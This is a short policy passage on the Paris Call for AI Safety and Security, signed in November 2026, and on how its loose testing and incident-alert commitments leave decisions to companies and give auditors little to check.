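International promises are even looser. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The shared alerts could help operators abroad, who otherwise depend on whatever a foreign company or government decides to tell them. But the testing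 promise lets each company decide when an outside test is appropriate, which is one of the decisions an auditor would need to check.
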